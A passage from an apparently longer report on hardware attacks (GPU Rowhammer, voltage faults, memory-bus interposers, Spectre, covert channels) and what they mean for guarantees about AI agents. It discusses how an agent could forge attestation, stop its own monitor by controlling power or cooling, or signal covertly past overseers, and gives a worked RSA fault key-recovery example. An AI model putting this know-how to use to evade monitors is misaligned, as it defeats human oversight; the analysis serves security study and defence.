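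### Flips in the memory of graphics processors

Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Many workstation GPUs use a type called GDDR6. Rowhammer researchers had largely neglected it, partly because its internal layout is secret and partly because GPUs take several times as long as ordinary processors to access their memory, which makes it harder to reach the number of accesses needed to flip a bit.

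In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues produced the first bit flips on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They found eight flips in the four banks they tested. In five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights, one flip in the highest bit of a weight's exponent reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%. Tom's Hardware reported the largest drop, from 80% to 0.1%. Lin and colleagues assumed that ECC was off, and Nvidia advised owners of most affected cards to turn it on.

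In spring 2026, two teams independently announced that they had used such flips to take over the host, the computer that the card is plugged into. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, found 94.8 flips per bank on an A6000, and *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, found 2.2. Both attacks corrupted the GPU's own page tables so that a program on the card could read and write the host's main memory. Andrew Kwong, one of the GDDRHammer researchers, called the outcome "complete compromise of the machine".

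Many computers contain an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. When it is on, a card with corrupted page tables still can't read or write main memory at will. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer and GeForge work only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in the computer's firmware settings. *GPUBreach* (2026), by Lin, Yan and colleagues, describes a third attack, announced on 3 April, that gained control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

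GPUBreach still assumed that ECC was off. The researchers considered this realistic because they had found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards that way by default. Owners have a reason to leave ECC off because it takes up memory and slows the card down. But at the time, turning it on protected against every published GPU attack, because bit flips were so rare that two hardly ever fell close enough together to defeat it.

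### GPUThor

GPUThor, which a team at the University of Toronto released in August 2026, made bit flips far more common. Lin and colleagues tested four cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, spending 24 hours on each of four memory banks per card. They also ran GPUHammer's method on the same cards for comparison. These figures are for cards with ECC off, and the times include both finding a usable flip and using it to gain elevated privileges.

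| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Minutes to gain privileges, GPUHammer | Minutes to gain privileges, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 | 1,313.9 | 1.1 |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 | 306 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 | 246.6 | 1.2 |
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,000 | 13 | 414.0 | 1.2 |

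The rates are approaching Blacksmith's 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. GDDR6 had looked much sturdier than main memory a year earlier because the attacks were weak. The thresholds are also a poor measure of a card's vulnerability. The A5000 had the highest threshold of the four cards, at 15,800 activations, but also by far the most flips.

ECC on these cards can correct one flip in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can look like a single error. With ECC on, the 387 blocks with double flips found across the four cards would therefore have caused errors that the cards could detect but not correct. The A5000 also had two blocks with triple flips, which could have caused errors that it didn't recognise.

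Lin and colleagues could test this directly only on the A6000, which they had in their laboratory. The other three cards belonged to a cloud company that didn't let customers turn ECC on. Across four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour, and one triple flip that it miscorrected. The card reported that error as corrected, but it had flipped a fourth bit and carried on with the damaged data.

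They then gained root on the host with ECC on. The triple flip allowed this even with the IOMMU on, because nothing crashed. More surprisingly, detected errors were sometimes enough. After the card detects an error it can't correct, it keeps running programs for up to about 10 milliseconds before shutting them down, and in that time a program can use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack. This version needed the IOMMU to be off. It took control of the host in less than a millisecond, so it didn't matter that the program on the card then crashed.

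Finding suitable flips without triggering the card's defences took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that nobody else was using the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root with ECC on for all four cards, but the experiments demonstrate this only for the A6000. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, judging by its flips, and the team estimated that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

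A program can do lasting harm to such a card without taking control of anything. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If every reset took 0.3 hours, a figure the team took from a study of GPU failures, a machine under continuous attack would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. The card also permanently retires the affected row after each error and replaces it with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth error in the same bank makes the card report itself as defective. An unprivileged program brought the A6000 to that stage within 18 hours, and a restart doesn't undo the change.

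The most serious result for a guarantee about an agent is that a program with permission to run its own code on this A6000 could gain control of the host's operating system. People who run untrusted code on a GPU often rely on that operating system to contain the code and record what it does. An agent that could only send requests to a fixed program would have much less influence over which rows that program activates, but none of these experiments tested that case.

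### Which accelerators researchers have tested

The A6000 and related GPUs are workstation cards, although cloud companies also rent them out. The largest AI models run on other hardware, for which the evidence is incomplete.

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on 1 gigabyte of memory in each of several other Nvidia cards and found no flips. Four of these were data-centre products: the A10, L4 and L40, which use GDDR6, and the A30, which uses HBM2. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked DRAM chips, and most of the leading AI accelerators use some version of it. The A10 had no flips even though it belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable cards and uses the same type of memory. The researchers suggest that the cards without flips may have different TRR, which a more sophisticated attack might get past, or may not be vulnerable, but testing one attack can't show which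 explanation is right.

They also found no flips in workstation cards from Nvidia's Ada generation, which succeeded Ampere, but TechSpot reported that the GDDRHammer team's attack worked on both generations. The reports may concern different cards or memory chips. The discrepancy matters because Ada cards are common in data centres.

GPUThor's tests did not include the A100, an earlier mainstay of AI data centres, its successor the H100, or any card from the newer Blackwell generation. *GPUBreach* stated in spring 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. But in GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues cite tests on a laboratory rig in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip at about 20,000 activations, not much above the A5000's threshold. It is not known whether a program on a real accelerator can activate rows that fast and get past the defences. Nvidia's security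 notice suggested that several generations might be affected, including Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation.

Newer data-centre cards have protections that the A6000 lacks. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so one program can no longer shut down everyone else's. The latest versions of HBM also have error correction within the memory chips. Lin and colleagues argue that these measures make attacks harder but not impossible, because several flips close together can still defeat the correction. All these GPU experiments used Nvidia cards, so they provide no direct evidence about accelerators from Google, Amazon or AMD.

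### What manufacturers have changed, and at what cost

Nvidia's main recommendation for graphics cards has been ECC, which on GDDR6 cards uses 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. GPUThor showed that ECC isn't sufficient, and Nvidia issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the researchers published. ECC is still worth having because it lengthened an attack on the A6000 from about a minute to days. Administrators can also monitor for the burst of corrected errors that an attack produces, although the count of detected errors excludes any that ECC misses.

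Some processors can refresh rows at risk of bit flips from outside the memory chip. ρHammer reports that turning on an Intel option of this kind eliminated nearly all the flips its attack had caused on DDR4. The paper urges computer makers to support the option on future Intel machines.

For DDR5, the Phoenix researchers found that tripling the refresh rate stopped their attack but reduced performance by 8.4%. AMD released firmware updates for its desktop processors in September 2025. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), reports that in October 2026 AMD made a setting called Mixed Refresh Mode, which changes how the controller schedules refreshes, the default in new firmware for a range of Ryzen motherboards. This mechanism differs from the one the Phoenix team measured, so the 8.4% figure doesn't apply, and Antipov found no published measurement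 of the slowdown. The change may also make computers unstable if their memory is tuned to run faster than standard. Switching back to the old mode restores the previous behaviour but removes the extra protection.

Antipov also notes that nobody has confirmed a real-world Rowhammer attack. Everything known about its effects comes from laboratories, and people who run home computers have some reason to resent paying for the defence. Cloud companies have more reason to want it, because they run strangers' programs side by side. Google, which has helped fund academic research on Rowhammer and co-wrote the Phoenix paper, considers protection against it a requirement for keeping customers' programs apart.

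Google also criticizes the existing measures, arguing that TRR and ECC offer only probabilistic protection and that an attacker who understands how a particular TRR works can bypass it. Encrypting the memory doesn't help much either unless the system can also verify that nobody has altered the data, because a flip in encrypted memory still changes what the program reads, even if the attacker can't choose the result.

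Google and the Phoenix researchers favour per-row activation counting (PRAC), in which the memory chip keeps a separate count for every row. When a count gets too high, the chip alerts the memory controller, which gives the chip time to respond. Because the chip counts every activation, an attack can't evade it by using more rows than the chip can track or by careful timing. PRAC is much closer than TRR to something one could prove secure, but a proof would still need physical assumptions, namely that the count limit is below the real threshold of the weakest cell and that the chip protects every row within the blast radius. Half-Double showed that designers can get that radius wrong.

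PRAC's counters take up space, and updating them takes time. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how much overhead such designs would add on GPUs. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, has approved PRAC for future versions of DDR5 and for LPDDR6, an upcoming type of low-power memory. According to Google, current DDR5 systems don't support it. Because the counters are part of the memory chip, a firmware update can't add them to modules already in use.

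## Faults caused through voltage, heat and physical access

Rowhammer corrupts stored data. A processor can also miscalculate with intact data if its circuits have too little time or voltage to produce the correct result, and on many computers software controls both the timing and the voltage.

### Why a circuit needs time and voltage

A processor works in steps set by a clock. Between one tick and the next, signals pass through chains of transistors, and at each tick the processor stores whatever values have arrived at the ends of the chains. These values are reliable only if the slowest signal has settled in time:

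t(V, T) ≤ 1 / f

where t is the time the slowest signal needs, V is the supply voltage, T is the temperature and f is the number of ticks per second. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so t rises as V falls. If the clock is too fast or the voltage too low, the processor stores a value that is still changing, and some of its bits may be wrong. The program has no way to tell, since a wrong 1 looks exactly like a right one. A chip in this condition violates an assumption of the Silver proof.

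Supplying extra voltage would give a chip more margin against faults, but its switching power is proportional to f × V², so lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of that power. Processors therefore run close to the lowest voltage that works at each speed, and they let privileged software adjust voltage and speed as the workload changes.

Heat, cold and even lasers can also push a chip outside its limits, as Govindavajhala and Appel did to memory chips with a lamp.

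### What one wrong signature reveals

In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that a wrong answer from a cryptographic computation can reveal a secret key to an attacker. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001) sets out their argument in full.

Their main example is RSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages. The signer chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, publishes their product N together with a number e, and keeps a matching number d secret. To sign a message x, the signer computes S = x^d mod N, the remainder when x^d is divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that S^e mod N equals x. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out p and q from N, because anyone who knows p and q can easily find d.

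Most implementations use a shortcut that is about four times as fast. They calculate the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combine the two results. This works because only one number between 0 and N − 1 leaves any given pair of remainders when divided by p and by q.

In a small example, p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, with e = 3 and d = 27. Primes used in practice have hundreds of digits. To sign the message 7, the computer calculates that 7^27 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 6 when divided by 11. The only number below 55 with both remainders is 28, so the signature is 28.

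Now suppose that a single bit flip in the first half of the calculation turns the 3 into a 2. The second half still gives 6, and the combined result is 17. The correct and faulty signatures leave the same remainder when divided by q, so their difference is a multiple of q. They leave different remainders when divided by p, so it isn't a multiple of p. The greatest common divisor of the difference and N must then be q itself:

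gcd(28 − 17, 55) = 11 = q

Computers can find a greatest common divisor quickly even for enormous numbers. Dividing 55 by 11 gives p, and the attacker can then work out d.

The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra noticed that an attacker who knows the message needs only one faulty signature and doesn't need the correct one. Checking the faulty signature gives 17^3 mod 55 = 18 instead of 7, and gcd(7 − 18, 55) is again 11.

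The attack works with any kind of error, however many bits it changes, as long as the other half of the calculation is correct. Computers that don't use the shortcut are harder to attack. Boneh and colleagues estimated that for a 1,024-bit N, an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty signatures, each with a single flipped bit. The errors can have any cause, including sabotage, a power glitch or a design mistake in the chip, and some processors make errors without any interference.

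Boneh and colleagues' argument was theoretical when they published it, and they knew of no physical experiments. They recommended that a device check every result before releasing it. Without this check, a failure of correct computation also breaks the closed-channels part of faithful execution, because the key leaks through an output the device is supposed to produce.

### CLKSCREW and Plundervolt

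For a long time, fault injection required equipment attached to the target, often a smart card. Rowhammer removed that requirement for memory in 2014, and CLKSCREW did so for processors in 2017.

The CLKSCREW attack targeted TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors meant to protect sensitive code even from the main operating system. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) recounts that CLKSCREW's inventors found the operating system could still change the processor's clock speed and voltage. An attacker who had taken over the operating system could therefore cause faults in the protected code. On a Nexus 6 phone, the attack extracted encryption keys and got past a signature check, which let the attackers run their own program inside TrustZone. NIST's official vulnerability record, *CVE-2017-8252 Detail*, describes what appears to be the same flaw in many Qualcomm chips for phones,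 cars, wearables and network equipment.

Plundervolt did something similar to Intel processors, targeting Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program keep code and data in an enclave, a protected area that no other software can read or change. It also encrypts the enclave's memory and checks it for tampering. Researchers had already tried Rowhammer on SGX, but the check detected the changed memory and the whole computer halted, so SGX seemed immune to fault attacks.

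Murdock and colleagues got around the check by briefly lowering the voltage while the enclave was running. The error occurred inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong result and stored it as if it were correct. SGX was supposed to withstand attackers with root privileges. The attack needed those privileges but no physical access, so someone who had broken into the machine over a network could carry it out.

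In their original paper, Murdock and colleagues report that they could make multiplications and encryption instructions fail, but never additions or other simple operations. This is probably because the signals in simple operations have less circuitry to pass through. The faults were surprisingly regular. In one test, a program repeated the same multiplication until the answer changed, and the wrong answer always had the same bit flipped. Finding a suitable voltage took patience, because nothing happened if it was slightly too high and the computer crashed if it was too low. Chips of the same model also behaved differently.

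These faults were enough to recover an RSA key from one faulty signature, by the argument above, and to extract within minutes a key for AES, a standard encryption method.

Plundervolt also broke code that had nothing to do with cryptography. To find an item in a list, a program often multiplies the item's position by the size of each item. The compiler adds this multiplication, so the programmer never sees it. In a demonstration enclave whose source code had no bugs, a fault in the multiplication produced an address outside the protected area, and the enclave then wrote a secret into memory that the attacker controlled. Dullien's linked list failed in much the same way. Murdock and colleagues concluded that formally verified code is vulnerable too, because the attack breaks the instruction set specification that the verification relies on.

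The researchers reported the weakness to Intel in June 2019, and two other teams reported it that August. Intel (2019) rated the problem as high severity in a December advisory covering five generations of its Core processors and some Xeon server chips. Intel's firmware update can turn off software control of the voltage. Enclaves can prove to a remote user that this control is off, and Intel replaced the keys used for that proof so that unpatched machines could no longer pass as safe.

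Murdock and colleagues called this an ad hoc remedy, since other power-management features might allow similar attacks. The hardware that sets the voltage also remained exposed. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2021) presents a $30 device that controls the voltage from the motherboard and worked on patched machines.

### Voltage faults on shared FPGAs

A program without access to voltage settings may still be able to cause a voltage drop through its own activity. This is easiest on an FPGA, the type of reconfigurable chip that Silver ran on. Several users can share one FPGA, each with a separate region, but all the regions draw current through the same wiring. If one user's circuits suddenly draw a lot of current, the voltage dips across the chip, and signals in another user's region may not settle in time.

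In 2018, Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori showed in *FPGAhammer* that such voltage dips could reveal the AES key of a circuit in another region of the chip. The attacker needed only permission to load a design onto part of the chip. The attack broke the isolation that the design tools had enforced by keeping the two users' logic and wires apart.

No update can remove the shared wiring from existing chips. Cloud companies have mostly avoided the problem by renting each FPGA to one customer at a time, and Amazon's cloud also rejects designs that contain a type of circuit used in early attacks. Researchers later caused voltage drops with more ordinary-looking circuits, so screening designs can't rule out the attack. An agent that writes hardware designs could in principle produce such a circuit without access to a voltage control.

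### Attestation and encrypted memory

SGX and TrustZone are trusted execution environments, which protect a program from the rest of the computer it runs on. Newer versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Companies sell this protection as confidential computing, which is meant to let customers use the cloud without having to trust the cloud company with their data.

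A customer who can't inspect the machine relies on attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which code it is running. When a virtual machine starts, trusted firmware records a fingerprint of its initial contents, called the launch measurement. On request, the chip signs a report containing this measurement, and the customer compares it with the expected value. This works only if the signing key stays secret and nobody can alter the recorded measurement. The report describes the virtual machine at launch, so it can't show whether a later fault has changed the virtual machine.

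Data has to leave the processor to reach the memory modules, and someone could intercept it on the way. The processor therefore encrypts it first. In current server chips, the encrypted value depends on three things:

C = E(k, a, m)

where k is a secret key, a is the address in memory and m is the data. This formula has two weaknesses. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same C, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. And an old C remains valid indefinitely, so the processor can't tell whether it has received the latest value or an earlier one. Cryptographers call the missing property freshness.

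Early versions of SGX had neither weakness. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the version for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write, which protected it against this class of attack. The server versions dropped freshness protection to cover the much larger memories that cloud customers use.

### Devices on the memory bus

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, researchers demonstrated four attacks on these weaknesses. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

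WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read the encrypted traffic without changing it. If a memory location can hold only a few different values, an observer can work out which original value each encrypted value stands for and compile a dictionary. The attack worked on Intel servers with DDR4 memory.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with memory traffic so that two addresses led to the same place in memory, which gave the attacker a way into protected data. KU Leuven reported that the device cost less than 50 euros and worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. Both companies had released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but those fixes didn't stop this one. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that WireTap and Battering RAM defeated attestation as well as confidentiality.

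Both attacks were limited to DDR4, while the newest servers use DDR5. TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers and others announced in October 2025, extended the dictionary method to DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack could extract keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys, which let anyone who has them sign false reports. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that Nvidia's Confidential Compute can't be trusted after such an attack either. Confidential Compute protects work on GPUs, so the problem also affects the hardware that runs neural networks.

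WireTap and TEE.fail were passive attacks. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented the first interposer that actively interferes with DDR5. Built from $159 of parts, it drops selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the old value stays in memory and decrypts correctly when the processor next reads it. DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection, so it doesn't have to break the encryption.

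The most serious results concern TDX. Trusted firmware fills each new page table with empty entries, but DDRop discards those writes, leaving data that the attacker put there beforehand. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address. This is the same kind of failure as in the Rowhammer attacks on page tables, but it comes from a dropped write instead of a flipped bit.

With that access, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original state. The victim's attestation report didn't change. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode, and that TDX has an optional mode with stronger checks.

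The stronger mode doesn't prevent the other main result. The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The chip then signed a report containing the false measurement. The signature was genuine and the signing key was still secret, but the report described code that wasn't running. An overseer who relied on such a report to confirm which agent a server was running could approve a different agent.

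### Whose job is it to stop physical attacks?

Intel and AMD do not regard most of these attacks as product failures because their threat models, which list the attackers and methods a system is meant to withstand, exclude these methods. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) responded to the TEE.fail attack by reaffirming an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

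There are practical reasons for this position. *TEE Anchor* explains that fixing the repeated encrypted values would mean changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so an update can't fix existing chips. It also notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to reach the machine to fit the device.

Many customers seem to have expected more protection against physical attacks. Keysight maintains that confidential computing always excluded such attacks, but Murdock and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Intel had designed SGX to withstand attackers with unrestricted physical access, such as a cloud company in a hostile country. That year, Intel told the *VoltPillager* team that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside the threat model. The early SGX encryption was clearly a defence against someone tampering with memory,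 so the disagreement is partly about which physical attacks are in scope.

The people with the easiest physical access to a server work for the cloud company or its contractors. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access as risks. A customer who has to trust the company's guards and technicians is still trusting the company, at least in part.

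### Agents with actuators or control of power and cooling

None of these companies mentions artificial agents in its statements. They exclude attacks based on the method used, regardless of who or what carries them out, so a guarantee based on trusted execution doesn't cover an agent that can open a server, whether with a robot arm or by instructing a technician.

The exclusion is easiest to defend when the software on a machine and the people who can touch it are separate threats, but the interposer attacks combine the two. DDRop assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and BIOS and can visit the machine once, briefly. The rest of the attack takes place in software, so an agent that had taken over a server would need physical help only once. This is still a demanding requirement, because few agents have any actuators near their own hardware. Human researchers built and installed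 the devices in all of the experiments above.

Intel's threat model covers an agent with permission to change a processor's voltage through software, and the Plundervolt update addresses this case. If the agent instead controls the voltage through separate hardware on the motherboard, the attack is out of scope according to Intel's reply to *VoltPillager*, even though the fault inside the processor may be identical.

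An agent with full control of its operating system would rarely need voltage faults to change itself, because it could edit its own files. These faults matter more when the agent's overseers have put something beyond the operating system's reach, such as a monitor or a signing key in an enclave. Murdock and colleagues similarly saw no security threat on older Intel processors without SGX, because only privileged users could change the voltage. They advised that hypervisors should never give untrusted virtual machines access to voltage controls, and found no real system that did.

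Controlling the cooling is a much less precise way for an agent to cause faults. Temperature affects whether signals settle in time, but changing the air temperature affects every component at once, so other parts might fail first. Intel's wording about opening the case leaves unclear whether overheating a closed machine would be in scope. AMD excludes physical attacks in general, which probably includes overheating.

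An agent in charge of power or cooling could more easily shut a machine down. Trusted execution doesn't protect against this, because it isn't designed to guarantee that a program keeps running. If the machine hosts a monitor for the agent, the agent could stop the monitor without breaking any of the chip's security guarantees. The agent's overseers would have to notice that the monitor had stopped reporting and treat that as an alarm.

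## Side channels and the physical effects specifications omit

Bit flips and voltage faults break the first two parts of faithful execution, integrity and correct computation. The third part, closed channels, can fail without any fault. An instruction set defines the result of each operation, but usually not how long it takes, how much power it uses or what it leaves in a cache. All of these can depend on secret data and so reveal it.

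In a side channel, a program unintentionally leaks information through its timing, power use or some other physical effect, and an attacker picks it up. In a covert channel, a program deliberately varies such an effect to signal to a receiver it isn't supposed to contact. The same effect can often serve as either. For an agent, a side channel is mainly a way to learn about other programs or be observed by them, while a covert channel would let it send messages that its overseers don't see.

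### A password check that stops early

Suppose a program compares a guess with a stored password one character at a time and rejects the guess at the first wrong character. The password has n characters, each chosen from an alphabet of k. Someone who sees only "yes" or "no" may need k^n guesses to find it.

Someone with a good enough clock needs far fewer. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject, because the program goes on to the second. The attacker tries up to k characters in the first position, keeps the one with the longest delay, and moves on to the next position. This takes at most k × n guesses. For a password of eight lower-case letters,

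26^8 ≈ 209 billion, but 26 × 8 = 208

On a real machine, random delays would force the attacker to repeat each guess and average the results, but the total number of guesses would still grow linearly with the password's length instead of exponentially. The usual remedy is to compare every character, even after finding a wrong one.

The property that the early-stopping program lacks is called non-interference, which means that secrets do not affect what an observer sees. Let O(s) be everything the observer sees when the program starts in state s. The program is non-interferent if

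O(s) = O(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in secret data

Even the repaired password check fails this test, because its answer depends on the password. Proofs about such programs have to make an exception for specified outputs, as Parfait did by giving its emulator access to the device's specification.

The choice of O also determines how useful the theorem is. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) assumes an attacker who can make an observation in every clock cycle, which is more than most real attackers could do. But each observation is a function of the processor's modelled state, which includes caches and branch predictors but not the chip's temperature.

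### Traces in caches

Some leaks come from the program itself. In one of Reineke's examples, a program waits for either 1 second or 100 seconds depending on a secret, and the difference would be visible on any reasonable processor. Other leaks occur only on certain processors, such as the ARM Cortex-M3, whose multiplication times vary, and programmers can't tell from the instruction set which processors those are.

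Caches create a subtler leak. Reading data from a cache takes a few clock cycles, while reading it from main memory can take hundreds. If a program reads from an address that depends on a secret, the processor copies the block of memory around that address into the cache, and a later read from the same block will be fast. An attacker who can choose the later address and time the program can find out which block was copied. With 32-byte blocks, the attacker may learn all but the five lowest bits of the secret address.

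### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors also save time by predicting which path a program will take at a branch and starting down it before they know for certain. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but as MIT CSAIL explains, traces of it remain, and attackers have known how to read them since 2018.

One of Reineke's examples is a simple version of Spectre. A program checks that a position lies within a table before reading the entry there, so according to its logic nothing outside the table is accessible. But the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, reads a value from beyond the end of the table, and uses it to calculate the address of a second read. It then reverses both reads, leaving the registers and memory exactly as the instruction set requires. However, the second read has put a block into the cache, and which block depends on the value.

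Meltdown, which researchers disclosed with Spectre in January 2018, relied on a different shortcut. Some processors let an ordinary program's instructions briefly use data from the kernel before denying them access. MIT News pointed out that year that both problems arose from the way processors were designed, not from an ordinary software bug or a physical defect. Engineers could stop Meltdown by separating the kernel's memory from other programs, with some loss of speed. Spectre has been harder to remove because modern processors get much of their speed from prediction.

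### Recent attacks on Spectre defences

Many defences clear or isolate the processor's predictions when it switches from one program to another, or from a program to the kernel. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT described TONTOU, an attack on this approach. According to MIT News, there is always a gap, sometimes only a few instructions long, between clearing the predictions and using them, and code running in that gap can corrupt them again. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that the researchers could exploit the gap on both Intel and AMD chips. Their complete attack read kernel memory with 91.97% accuracy from an unprivileged account, with all modern defences against this variant of Spectre enabled.

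Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) classed the behaviour with problems that its existing guidance already covers. Intel said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and planned no further guidance. In saying this, Intel did not dispute that the gap exists.

A month later, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described an attack on programs that write new machine code while they run, as web browsers do to speed up the scripts in a page. After such a program replaces some of its code, the processor correctly executes the new instructions but may keep predictions it made for the old ones. The researchers used these old predictions to read arbitrary memory on modern Intel processors at 8 bytes per second. They also found the attack feasible in Firefox, at an estimated tens of bytes per second, but didn't build a complete browser attack. The attack failed against Oracle's GraalVM,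 which has a sandbox hardened against Spectre, because the system's own activity cleared the predictions too soon. The hardware makers replied that software should handle the problem, and Linux and Oracle have added defences.

Other recent results show how widespread the problem is:

- Researchers from CISPA and KU Leuven found that three commercial RISC-V designs were vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) gives a rate of 338 bytes per second for reading kernel memory on one of them. The RISC-V rule that accesses to main memory have no visible side effects evidently doesn't extend to timing.
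- On Cloudflare's cloud service, a program read a login token belonging to another customer's program at up to 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack.
- *SKYFALL* extracted data from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs privileged software on the host but, unlike the interposer attacks, no physical access.

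*SpecIBT* (2026) attributes the repeated failure of Spectre defences to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. TONTOU is a good example of the last, because the designers had in effect assumed that the predictions were cleared and used at the same instant.

Whether these seemingly slow rates matter depends on the size of the secret. At 12 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds to leak. At 338 bytes per second, the 128 billion bits of the 8-billion-weight Llama model would take a year and a half. So these attacks threaten keys and passwords much more than they threaten the weights of a large model.

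### Rowhammer as a way of reading

*RAMBleed* (Kwong, Genkin, Gruss and Yarom, 2020) used Rowhammer to read memory instead of changing it. Whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the data in neighbouring rows, so an attacker who owns such a cell can hammer it, check whether it flipped, and infer a neighbouring bit that belongs to someone else. On a DDR3 machine, the attack read bits of an RSA key from the remote-login program OpenSSH at about 0.3 bits per second with 82% accuracy. That was enough to reconstruct the whole 2,048-bit key, because the mathematical relations between the parts of an RSA key can be used to correct errors.

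The attack doesn't have to change the victim's memory, so checking that memory for tampering wouldn't reveal it. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't reliably stop the attack either, because correcting a flipped bit takes extra time, and an attacker who measures the delay can tell that a flip occurred.

Defences against Rowhammer can open timing channels. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) examines PRAC, the row-counting defence that Google and the Phoenix researchers favour, and a version of refresh management. When either defence refreshes rows at risk, other programs have to wait for memory, about 1,400 nanoseconds in the case of PRAC. One program can trigger a refresh by accessing a row often enough, and another can detect the delay.

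The researchers tested this in a simulator because both defences are optional features of DDR5. They measured how much information got through as

capacity = raw bit rate × (1 − H(e))

where e is the share of bits that arrive wrong and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If a tenth of the bits are wrong, the capacity is about 53% of the raw rate, and if half are wrong, it is zero. The covert channel based on PRAC carried 38.6 kilobits per second and the one based on refresh management carried 48.6, thousands of times as much as the Cloudflare attack. The team also built a side channel that could usually identify which website a browser on the same machine was loading.

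The channel works because PRAC always responds once a row reaches its limit, which makes it both good at preventing bit flips and reliable as a signal. Bostancı and colleagues could close the channel by refreshing at a fixed rate whatever programs did. At a Rowhammer threshold of 1,024 activations, this slowed the simulated system by an average of 7.0% compared with having no defence, and the slowdown grows as thresholds fall. Starting the counters at random values slowed the system much less on very vulnerable memory, but it reduced the channel's capacity by 86% instead of eliminating the channel.

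### Radio, sound and heat

A computer disconnected from every network loses its intended means of communication, but it still emits electromagnetic radiation, sound and heat. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have measured how much information can leak through these emissions. Their experiments include AirHopper (2014), BitWhisper (2015), Fansmitter (2016) and RAMBO (2024).

| Experiment | Physical effect | Receiver | Greatest distance | Rate |
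|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio waves from display hardware | Mobile phone | 7 metres | 104 to 480 bits per second |
| BitWhisper | Heat | Another computer | 40 centimetres | 1 to 8 bits per hour |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | Mobile phone | 8 metres | Up to 900 bits per hour |
| RAMBO | Radio waves from memory | Radio receiver | 7 metres | Up to 1,000 bits per second, over shorter distances |

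All four are covert channels. In each case, the isolated computer was already running software written to transmit, and the experimenters controlled a nearby receiver. The heat channel is so slow that a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours to send, and both computers would have to stay side by side the whole time.

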